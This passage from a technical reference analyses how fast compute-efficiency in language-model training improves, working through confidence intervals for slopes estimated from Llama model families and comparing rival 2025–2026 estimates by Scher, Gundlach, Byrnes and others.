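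The difference in slope corresponds to a fairly small difference in scores. Training the largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the smallest was trained on about the same amount of text, it took roughly a fiftieth of that. Across a fiftyfold difference in compute, a slope of 0.125 predicts a gap of 0.49 units between the two models, and a slope of 0.20 predicts 0.78. Switching between the Llama 3.1 and Llama 2 slopes therefore changes the predicted gap by about 0.3 units, or roughly six months of progress at the frontier. That is still enough to change the yearly gain from 4× to 20×. The slope may also have actually changed between generations, in which case no single average would describe both.

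The interval for Llama 3.1's Δb extends 0.16 below the estimate and 0.09 above it, but an interval calculated from a standard error should be symmetric. The estimate or one of the endpoints is probably a misprint. If the estimate should be 0.37, the midpoint of the interval, the gain is about 19× instead of 25×. Both round to the 20× in the table.

### Intervals that treat k as exact

The table's intervals include only one of the two main sources of error. Ho and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for Δb from the line of b over time, then converted each end into a gain using a fixed k. For the original Llama, the ends are exp(0.12/0.18) = 1.9 and exp(0.48/0.18) = 14, which the team rounded to 2× and 10×. The intervals are therefore conditional on k, but each k is the slope of a line through four models, and the table gives no interval for it.

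The omission is most visible at the frontier of algorithmic quality. All three rows estimate the same rate of progress from the same collection of models, but their intervals are 3× to 6×, 6× to 10× and 20× to 40×. Valid 95% intervals for one quantity would rarely be this far apart. A combined range of 3× to 40× captures some of the disagreement between families, but it still leaves out the error in each family's own slope.

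### Other routes to the same rate

In an appendix, the team tried several alternatives, and the results differ widely:

| Method | k | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three families, capability frontier | 0.168 | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Three families, algorithmic quality | 0.168 | 9× | 3× to 40× across families |
| Four families, including Qwen 2.5 | 0.1625 | 5× | about 1× to 20×, converted from Δb |
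| Least squares on compute and date | about 0.12 (implied) | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Capability buckets | not needed | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across buckets |
| All models, capability frontier | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| All models, algorithmic quality | 0.22 | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× (95%) |

Allowing distilled models back in adds Qwen 2.5, the only family from outside Meta. Its slope is 0.15, between those of Llama 3.1 and the original Llama, and it implies a gain of 8× a year on its own. This is mildly reassuring about the use of Meta's models, although one more family is too few to show how much k varies. The average gain falls only slightly, to 5× a year. The 95% interval for Δb is 0.0 to 0.5 units a year, and the lower end would mean no progress.

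The least-squares version estimates the effects of compute and release date together from all the models at once, without using the families. It gives a yearly improvement of 0.37 units with compute held fixed, and a gain of 20×. Those two numbers imply a k of about 0.12, compared with 0.22 from a fit to all models that ignores the date, so including the date almost halves the apparent effect of compute. Ho and colleagues warn that this split is hard to trust because of the same collinearity that affected the 2024 study.

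The bucket method avoids k. The team took a narrow band of capability, such as scores from 0.8 to 1.1, and found the first model in it with known compute. They then looked for later models in the band that each used less compute than any before. If at least three models qualified, a line through them gave the yearly reduction in compute. The estimated reduction was 3× a year for scores from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400× a year for scores from 1.2 to 1.5.

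Part of the problem is that the band is fairly wide. At a slope of 0.168, its width of 0.3 units corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute, or a year of progress at the central estimate. A later model near the bottom of the band can seem far more efficient than an earlier one near the top simply because it is less capable.

Short gaps between releases produce even more extreme estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction repeated every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. The team considers the method quite unreliable and used it only to check the main result.

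They also reversed the comparison, measuring how much scores rose among models with similar amounts of compute. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At the average slope of 0.168, that median is a gain of about 11× a year, close to the median from the capability buckets. Both checks suggest somewhat faster progress than the main estimate of 6×, but they use many of the same models and compute figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

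Fitting k to all models, regardless of date or family, gives the narrowest interval of any overall estimate, 2.6× to 4.8×. Ho and colleagues expect this approach to be biased. Recipes improved as compute grew, so the fitted slope is likely to be too high, which makes the estimated gain too low.

The interval is narrow partly because many models contribute to the slope. The 95% interval for k is only 0.19 to 0.24, and the interval for the gain is again calculated as if k were exact. Varying k across its interval, with Δb unchanged, would move the central estimate between 3.1× and 4.1×.

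The high slope also narrows the range of estimated gains, so the bias that lowers the estimate makes it look more precise too. The 95% interval for Δb runs from 0.20 to 0.34 units a year. The gains at the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 1.9 with k at 0.22, but would differ by a factor of 3.1 with k at 0.125.

The interval also depends on the choice of frontier. With the same k, it is 1.1× to 6.5× at the capability frontier. The trend in algorithmic quality is tidier because the team selected only models that set a record in b, so each point is higher than the one before.

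The family-based estimate for algorithmic quality is 9× a year, almost twice the upper limit of 4.8×.

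## Carrying the uncertainty of three families into the rate

Ho and colleagues' intervals for each Llama family treat the compute slope k as exact. A full interval for the yearly gain must also include the error in k, which is hard to do with three families.

The worked example below is this reference's own calculation from the rounded figures in the study's table of families. The central estimate is about 7× a year. Treating the spread between families as known gives a 95% interval of 3× to 29×. Including the uncertainty from estimating that spread with only three families widens the interval to 1.7× to 2,700×.

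### The rate as a function of the slope

Recipe quality b is the part of a model's score C that its training compute F does not explain:

b = C − k · ln F

Suppose the scores of the best models rise by c units a year while the natural logarithm of their compute rises by g. Then b rises by c − k · g a year. Dividing by k gives the logarithm of the yearly compute-efficiency gain, R:

ln R = c/k − g

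Neither c nor g depends on k, because the same models set capability records whatever the slope. The study lists the yearly rise in b (Δb) for three values of k. A straight line fitted to those three points gives a c of 0.608 units a year and a g of 1.731, which means that compute grew 5.6-fold a year. The line matches all three values of Δb to two decimal places.

The three rounded slopes average 0.167, for which the formula gives a gain of 6.8× a year. For the study's own average of 0.168, it gives 6.6×, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated 5.9×. The rounded table therefore doesn't quite agree with the study's headline figures, though the gap is small compared with the uncertainty.

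A lower k raises Δb as well as the amount of compute that each unit of Δb is worth. Holding Δb fixed leaves out the first effect:

| k | Yearly gain, Δb recalculated | Yearly gain, Δb fixed at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 360× | 55× |
| 0.10 | 78× | 25× |
| 0.12 | 28× | 14× |
| 0.167 | 6.8× | 6.8× |
| 0.20 | 3.7× | 5.0× |
| 0.25 | 2.0× | 3.6× |
| 0.35 | 1.0× | 2.5× |

Near the central estimate, lowering k by 10% multiplies the gain by about 1.2 if Δb stays fixed and by about 1.5 if Δb is recalculated. The larger figure applies to an error in k, because changing k also changes every model's b. At a slope of 0.35, growth in compute would explain all the improvement, so the gain would be 1×.

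### From three slopes to an interval

The slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.024 for their average. Three common methods turn this into very different intervals, even with c and g treated as exact:

| Method | 95% interval for the average k | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.120 to 0.214 | 3× to 29× |
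| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.063 to 0.270 | 1.7× to 2,700× |
| Resampling whole families | 0.12 to 0.20 | 4× to 28× |

The normal approximation extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, which would be correct if the true spread between families were known. Here the standard deviation is estimated from three values, and if they happen to lie close together, the interval is too short. For independent, normally distributed slopes, an interval calculated this way covers the true average only 81% of the time.

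Student's t distribution corrects for small samples by using a larger multiplier. With three values there are two degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 4.30. The resulting interval for k is 2.2 times as wide as the one from the normal distribution. Its lower end is 0.063, about half the lowest slope measured in the three families, and at that value the formula gives 2,700×.

Resampling gives a narrow interval for a different reason. The average of three slopes drawn from 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20 must lie between 0.12 and 0.20. One redraw in 27 consists of Llama 3.1 three times, and one in 27 consists of Llama 2 three times. These redraws give the two extreme averages, and each makes up more than 2.5% of all redraws, so the middle 95% runs from the lowest slope to the highest. The range of three independent values misses the population median only if all three fall on the same side of it, which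 happens a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval is closer to a 75% interval.

The t method is formally justified for unequal groups. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, recommend estimating the quantity of interest separately in each group and applying an ordinary t-test to the group estimates. They build on a result by Bakirov and Székely, who showed that the test does not reject a true value too often when some estimates are noisier than others. Slopes can differ in this way because one fitted to models of nearly equal size is noisier than one fitted to a wide range of sizes. The spread between the fitted slopes already includes this noise, so it need not be added separately.

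With three groups, the guarantee holds for intervals of 80% confidence and above. The same data give these intervals for the yearly gain:

| Confidence level | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1× to 27× |
| 90% | 2.3× to 97× |
| 95% | 1.7× to 2,700× |
| 99% | 0.8× with no upper limit |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 95% raises the top of the interval almost thirtyfold. Most of the 95% interval's width therefore comes from slopes that fit the data poorly but that three observations cannot rule out at that level.

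The upper limit of 2,700× is also very sensitive to rounding. A slope of 0.124 for Llama 3.1 would round to the 0.12 in the table and bring the average to the study's 0.168. Refitting c and g with that slope lowers the upper limit to about 1,200×. It also falls to about 1,200× if Llama 3.1's Δb, which may be a misprint, is 0.37 rather than 0.40. The lower limit hardly changes in either case. The data therefore give a usable lower limit, but the upper limit mostly reflects the possibility that the slope might be very low.

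### How many families would be enough

With two families, the t multiplier rises to 12.7. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 alone, the 95% interval for the average slope k is −0.35 to 0.67, which includes zero. If k were zero, extra compute would do nothing, so no amount of it could match an improvement in methods. As k approaches zero from above, the calculated gain grows without limit, so the interval for the gain has no upper end.

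A fourth family helps a great deal. With Qwen 2.5, whose slope is 0.15, the interval for the average k shrinks to 0.107 to 0.218, and the gain to between 3× and 53×, if c and g stay the same. Part of the improvement is luck, because Qwen's slope happened to fall between the others. Most of it comes from having another independent value, as the next table shows. It keeps the average and standard deviation of the three Llama slopes and changes only the number of families:

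| Families | 95% interval for the yearly gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7× to 2,700× |
| 4 | 2.4× to 76× |
| 5 | 2.9× to 35× |
| 6 | 3.2× to 25× |
| 9 | 3.8× to 16× |
| 12 | 4.1× to 14× |
| 30 | 5.0× to 9.9× |

Nine families would be enough to estimate the gain to within roughly a factor of two in either direction. Keeping the top of the interval strictly within twice the central estimate would take twelve. The fourth and fifth families would narrow the interval far more than the tenth and eleventh, so usable data on even two more families would greatly improve the estimate.

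These figures assume that the families are independent draws from the whole industry, but Meta's teams probably carried over data, code and habits from one generation to the next. If the slopes have a correlation of r for that reason, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of

√((1 + 2r)/(1 − r))

The numerator accounts for error that all three slopes share, which averaging does not remove. The denominator accounts for the shared influence making the slopes look more alike than slopes from different companies would. At a correlation of 0.1, the top of the 95% interval rises from 2,700× to about 70,000×. Above 0.35, the interval for k includes zero and the gain has no upper limit. The value of r can't be estimated from three families from one developer, because that would require comparing them with other developers' families.

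Economists have studied the same problem in surveys that sample people from a few states or schools. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that no particular number of groups guarantees a reliable interval. Twenty can be enough in favourable cases, but 200 can be too few if one group dominates the data. They also criticise Ibragimov and Müller's method for assuming that each group's estimate is roughly normal because it averages many nearly unrelated observations. That assumption fails when members of a group share a common influence. Likewise, testing more Llama models would not make the slopes of different recipes follow a normal distribution.

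The intervals above are for the average slope across recipes. Estimating the slope of one new recipe, perhaps the one behind the current best model, requires a prediction interval. Calculated from the three Llama slopes, that interval is −0.04 to 0.37, which again includes zero.

### When the quantity is a ratio

The formula divides c by k, and ratios cause trouble for standard methods when the denominator might be near zero. One of the most common methods is the delta method, which replaces a curve with its tangent at the central estimate. The slope of the curve relating k to ln R is −c/k², so

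standard error of ln R ≈ (c/k²) × standard error of k = 21.9 × 0.024 = 0.53

With the t multiplier of 4.30, ln R could be off by 2.27 in either direction, which is a factor of 9.6 in R. The interval for the gain is then 0.7× to 66×, whereas converting the ends of the interval for k directly gives 1.7× to 2,700×. Both ends of the first interval are too low because the tangent has a constant slope, while the true curve gets steeper as k falls and flatter as k rises.

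Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the delta method for 95% intervals only if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. The standard error here is 14% of the denominator, well within that limit, but Franz based the rule on simulations with samples of 20 and 500, where the t multiplier is close to 2. Here the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval for k reaches 62% of the way from the average to zero, and the delta method's tangent at the average no longer approximates the ratio well over that range.

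Monte Carlo simulation avoids the tangent approximation by drawing thousands of values of k from a chosen distribution, calculating a gain from each and taking the middle 95% of the gains. The result still depends on the distribution. A normal distribution gives about 3× to 29× again. With the t distribution, about 1% of the values are negative. Discarding them as impossible, which looks like routine data cleaning, lowers the top of the interval from 2,700× to about 340×.

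The average of the simulated gains is useless in either case. Franz explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value, because draws close to zero produce arbitrarily large results. Running more simulations won't make the average converge. The median stays near 6.8×.

Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, handles errors in both parts of a ratio. It finds the values of the ratio that fit the data, without calculating the ratio's standard error. A candidate value ρ of c/k fits if the difference c − ρ · k is within its own margin of error of zero, and the interval contains every ρ that fits. If c is exact, the result is the same as dividing c by each end of the interval for k.

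The method becomes useful once c has an error too. For the original Llama, the 95% interval for Δb extends 0.18 units either way. Assigning this error to c, and treating it as independent of the error in k, gives the condition

(0.608 − 0.167ρ)² ≤ 0.18² + (0.103ρ)²

where 0.103 is half the width of the t interval for k. The values of ρ that satisfy it run from 2.00 to 9.87. Subtracting g and converting from logarithms gives 1.3× to 3,400×. The following table shows how much each kind of error contributes:

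| Errors included | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Trend only, k exact | 2.3× to 20× |
| k only, t multiplier | 1.7× to 2,700× |
| Both, normal multiplier for k | 1.9× to 46× |
| Both, t multiplier for k | 1.3× to 3,400× |

The study's table treats k as exact, an approach Franz calls the zero-variance method and advises against. In this example, the method captures most of the uncertainty below the estimated rate but misses nearly all of the uncertainty above it. An analyst checking whether progress could be as slow as 2× a year would lose little by using it, but it would badly mislead one checking whether progress could be as fast as 50× a year.

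Fieller's method can also return an unbounded interval. With only Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and c treated as exact, it accepts every gain except those between 0.03× and 0.44×. The accepted values below 0.03× come from negative slopes, which make no practical sense, and those above 0.44× have no upper limit. Switching to a method that always gives two finite limits is risky because, by a theorem of Gleser and Hwang that Franz cites, any such method for a ratio may fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The same problem arises if researchers publish a ratio only when its interval is finite.

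Franz's worked example uses a set of published measurements in which the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods all gave limits below 10.

### Resampling methods for few groups

Many economists use the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. It keeps every family in every redraw, so it cannot produce a sample containing one family three times. To test whether the average slope could be 0.10, it subtracts 0.10 from each family's slope, then repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and recalculates the t-statistic. If few of the recalculated t-statistics are as extreme as the original, the test rejects 0.10. The interval consists of all the values the test does not reject.

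MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a version of this method for routine use, but three families are too few for it. Each family's sign is either kept or reversed, which gives only eight patterns. Two of these, with all signs kept or all reversed, always produce a statistic as extreme as the original. Counting ties, no candidate value can therefore have a probability below 2/8, or 25%. A 95% interval excludes only values with a probability below 5%, so it would cover every possible slope. A finite interval would need at least six families, which lower the minimum probability to 2/64, or about 3%. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) also contains a proof that a standard version of the method fails, however many groups there are, when the variation between groups has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite.

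Leaving out one family at a time is simpler and more informative here:

| Family left out | Average k | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.16 | 7.9× |
| Llama 2 | 0.15 | 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 4.4× |

Dropping Llama 3.1 makes the largest difference because its slope is unusual. The range of 4.4× to 10× is not a confidence interval, because any two of the averages share a family and none includes a family outside the original three. The jackknife is a method for turning leave-one-out results into a standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues find that it tends to be more reliable than the usual formula in regressions with many groups of unequal size. For a plain average of three slopes, it gives exactly the same standard error as the usual formula, 0.024, so a confidence interval still needs the t multiplier.

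### Adding a prior

All of these methods estimate how much recipes differ using only three slopes. A hierarchical Bayesian model lets an analyst add other knowledge. It treats each family's slope as a draw from a wider population of recipes whose average slope and spread are unknown. The analyst states in advance, as a prior, which spreads are plausible, and the data then update that prior.

The prior on the spread between groups hardly matters when there are many groups, but with three it can determine the answer. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) showed this with data on coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test. It used a uniform prior, which treats all spreads as equally plausible. With results from eight schools, this prior gave sensible estimates of how much the benefit of coaching varied between schools. With only the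 first three schools, it gave substantial probability to unrealistically large spreads. With one or two groups, a uniform prior doesn't produce a valid probability distribution.

Gelman's remedy for the three schools was a half-Cauchy prior. It is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so very large spreads are unlikely but not impossible. He set its scale to 25 points, a bit more than the expected spread between schools. This removed most of the unrealistic upper tail and left the well-supported values almost unchanged.

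The same approach works for the Llama slopes. The calculation below treats the three fitted slopes as exact and puts a uniform prior on the average k. The half-normal prior falls off much faster than the half-Cauchy. With a scale of 0.05, it gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between recipes is below about 0.10.

| Prior on the spread between recipes | 95% credible interval for the average k | Yearly gain |
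|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.27 to 0.60 | 0.5× with no upper limit |
| Half-normal, scale 0.10 | 0.075 to 0.259 | 1.9× to 610× |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.05 | 0.085 to 0.249 | 2.0× to 230× |
| Half-normal, scale 0.05 | 0.102 to 0.231 | 2.5× to 68× |
| Half-normal, scale 0.025 | 0.122 to 0.211 | 3.1× to 26× |

A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.05 lowers the upper limit from an absurd 2,700× to 68×, but the limit then depends heavily on the analyst's choice of scale. Doubling the scale raises it to 610×, and halving the scale lowers it to 26×. All three scales are compatible with the observed standard deviation of 0.042, so the data give little basis for choosing among them. The lower limit is more robust, staying between 1.9× and 3.1×.

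Expert advice does not settle the choice either. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) supports the half-Cauchy as a sensible default, while *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favours a half-normal with a scale of 1. That scale suits variables rescaled to typical values near 1, but for slopes of around 0.17 it would rule out almost nothing. With the scale held at 0.05, switching from the half-normal to the half-Cauchy more than triples the upper limit.

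A tight prior can also make the interval too narrow. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.025 would do this if companies' recipes differ more than Meta's three generations did, and researchers could not detect the problem from the Llama data. They can guard against it by reporting the result under several scales, along with the interval from the data alone.

The prior can also be restated as a claim about slopes, which people can check. A gain above 100× a year requires a slope below 0.096. At that slope, a model trained with 50 times as much compute as a smaller one from the same family would score at most 0.38 units higher. The difference would be 0.47 units for Llama 3.1, which has the flattest slope of the four measured families. An analyst who rules out gains above 100× is therefore assuming that the average recipe's slope is not even flatter than Llama 3.1's. Results from other developers'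 model families could show whether that is right.

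## Rival estimates in 2025 and 2026, and the errors their intervals leave out

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year depends on a compute slope that they could measure in only three model families. Other researchers have avoided using this slope, either by comparing models of equal ability or by training small models themselves. Their estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, partly because they measured different things. Most of their intervals leave out errors in the compute figures and the possibility that better methods save more compute at some scales than at others.

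### A separate trend for each level of ability

The most direct approach is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check and considered it unreliable. Aaron Scher made it the main analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

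Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and averages their results on ten benchmarks into an index. For every fifth point on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any model before them. A line through the logarithm of their compute gave a yearly rate. Scher then removed one of these record-setting models at a time, worked out the records again and refitted the line, which produced the ranges in the last column:

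| Index score | Record-setting models | Yearly gain | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

A weighted average of the slopes, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median is 16×. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where at most two models set records.

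Much of the difference between the two results comes from the trend at 45 points. Without it, the weighted average would be 25×. The first model in the data to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, using far less compute by outside estimates. Scher points out that training methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

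Scher finds the leave-one-out ranges reassuring because even the lowest rate is about 8× or more at eight of the nine levels. This makes it unlikely that a single odd model explains the fast progress. But at three levels the highest rate is at least several hundred times the lowest, so the exact rate can depend heavily on one model.

A critic of the analysis at first blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B for the high figures. Scher reran it without them and got a weighted average of 44× and a median of 16×. The critic accepted this but still thought the method unreliable, because the results varied so widely with choices that should not matter much. One such choice is which compute estimates to trust. The rate at 10 points fell from 70× to 1.2× when Scher used only the estimates Epoch AI rated as confident. Using all the estimates raised the overall median from 16× to 70× and gave a rate at 50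 points of more than 10^16× a year, based on three models released within about two months.

Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but said that most versions of the analysis gave between 10× and 100×, well above Scher's previous estimate of 3×. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200× that comes from personal judgement rather than from the fit. The critic made a fairly similar forecast, that the compute needed to reach 65 points would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, with an 80% range of roughly 4× to 60×.

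As a further check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with around a tenth of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to about 40× a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it needs less compute for training but more for each answer. Reasoning can't explain the whole reduction, because the two models were also about equally capable before post-training.

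### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured how quickly developers can catch up, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat an ability falls once someone has reached it. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much more the leading developers can achieve with a given amount of compute because of better methods.

Followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on a leading model's output. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

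Catch-up is not necessarily the faster of the two, though. If extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, old methods would need enormous training runs to match the newest models, and better methods would therefore save an enormous amount of compute. Nobody carries out those runs, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Catch-up is easier to observe because the models trained with less compute exist.

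The choice between the two affects which models belong in the data. Scher kept distilled models because distillation is one way developers catch up, while Ho and colleagues dropped them. Scher's estimate of 16× to 60× and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The rate of catching up also depends on which model sets the starting point. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for their ability, so they were easy to match with less. The critic suggested estimating separate rates for catching up with models like these and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, but compute figures for the second group are lacking. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute and left it out. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the estimated trend at that level is too steep.

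### Savings that grow with scale

Both kinds of estimate usually assume that a better recipe saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with two designs for language models, the transformer and the older LSTM, which it replaced. They trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

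loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute could remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (These figures come from the revised study. Epoch AI quotes 6.3× and 26× from the first version.) The two exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

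Most other innovations saved a similar share of compute at every scale, and their combined effect was modest. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the gains measured in separate tests gave a predicted total gain of 21.7× over the LSTM, but a model with all the improvements achieved only 7.9×.

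Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352×. Another 3.7× comes from Chinchilla scaling, a correction made after a 2022 study showed that developers had been making models too large for their data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

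Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation relies on LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the target. The 95% intervals for the exponents are at most 0.001 either way, but they reflect only the scatter of the results around the fitted curves. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485× or 35,860×. The yearly rate is far less uncertain, because over 11 years those totals work out to 1.8× and 2.6× a year, around a central estimate of 2.1×.

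There is a more basic problem with the yearly rate. In terms of the capability score, a scale-dependent innovation changes the compute slope k itself, so the lines for the old and new recipes are no longer parallel. Suppose the old recipe has a slope of 0.15, the new one has a slope of 0.18, and they perform equally well at some small amount of compute. The saving then depends on how far above that point the comparison takes place:

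| Old recipe's compute, relative to the point where the two are equal | Compute saved by the new recipe |
|---|---|
| 100× | 2.2× |
| 10,000× | 4.6× |
| 1,000,000× | 10× |

All three savings are correct, and no interval around a single number could describe them. A developer that used more compute every year would also appear to improve its methods every year, even if it kept using the same new recipe.

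The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but use more compute each year. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. When savings depend on scale, a rate is well defined only if the researcher states both the scale and the baseline.

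It is less clear how much this matters for recent progress. The switch to transformers happened years ago, and the experiments covered neither better data nor reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by savings that grow with scale.

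### What the measured gains consist of

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the first version of these results to argue that the eight-month halving time from 2024 is mostly an artifact. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes imagines a world that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale by 2025, the 2024 method would show a tenfold algorithmic improvement, or about 1.4× a year, even though the algorithms had not changed.

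Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have saved less than 10× in training compute since 2018, or about 1.3× a year. Much of the remaining savings comes from better data, including distillation. Engineers also make chips run more efficiently, which reduces the cost of training but not the number of operations. These gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

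Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that efficiency improves about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might count the recovery as a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, but an outsider would already have included it in the growth of compute.

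Byrnes tests this account on nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2. Training nanochat cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes's rough breakdown is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40×, or 1.7× a year. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, offers the breakdown as a plausible story rather than a measurement.

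A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three model families trained without distillation. Gopher, from 2021, matches Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, on the HellaSwag benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, although no algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Training recipes can therefore differ greatly in ways that a list of published innovations misses. But the older family is more efficient, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress over time. It fits better with Whitfill's objection that developers' methods differ at any given date.

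Dwarkesh Patel and Han measured the role of data experimentally in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one model recipe and one public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the most compute they used, better data had reduced the compute needed by 12× over the six years, and better model recipes by 3.7×.

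If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to 44×. Switching both from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions saved only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. The paper describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but this difference suggests a substantial overlap, like the one Gundlach and colleagues found.

Patel and Han give an interval of 1.49× to 1.65× a year, which is far narrower than any interval from published models but extends only one standard deviation each way. A 95% interval would be about 1.4× to 1.7×, which still excludes 3×. They assigned the recipes and data themselves, so differences between developers could not bias the result in the way Whitfill described.

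Their interval reflects only the variation between repeated training runs. The result also depends on which recipe and text collection represent each year, how carefully they tuned each recipe, and which benchmarks they used. Model size is another source of error, because a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten million times as much compute as their largest run. Some innovations help mainly large models, which would make 1.57× too low for the frontier, but careful data filtering may help small models more, which would make it too high.

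### Errors in the compute figures

Studies of published models depend on estimates of training compute, and random errors in those estimates do not simply cancel out. Scher's method is especially vulnerable because it looks for the lowest compute at each level of ability. Underestimating a model's compute can create a false record, and overestimates usually don't offset this because a model that sets no record doesn't affect the result. Early versions of the analysis gave rates of about 200× a year because of wrong figures for a couple of models, which Scher then corrected.

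Random errors affect a compute slope differently. They scatter the models along the compute axis without changing their scores, so a line through them becomes flatter. With many models, the fitted slope approaches

k · V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the true logarithm of compute and N is the variance of the errors. Suppose many models lie evenly across a fiftyfold range of compute, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two. The fitted slope would be about 73% of the true one. In the worked example based on the Llama families, a reduction of that size would raise the estimated gain from 6.8× to about 27× a year.

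With only four models in a family, chance matters more than this flattening. Factor-of-two errors in compute would lower the slope by about 6% on average, but would typically move it by about a quarter in either direction, which is roughly the spread between the three Llama slopes. Meta published its models' sizes and the amount of data it trained them on, so errors in their compute are probably much smaller. Adding families from companies that keep this information private would be riskier.

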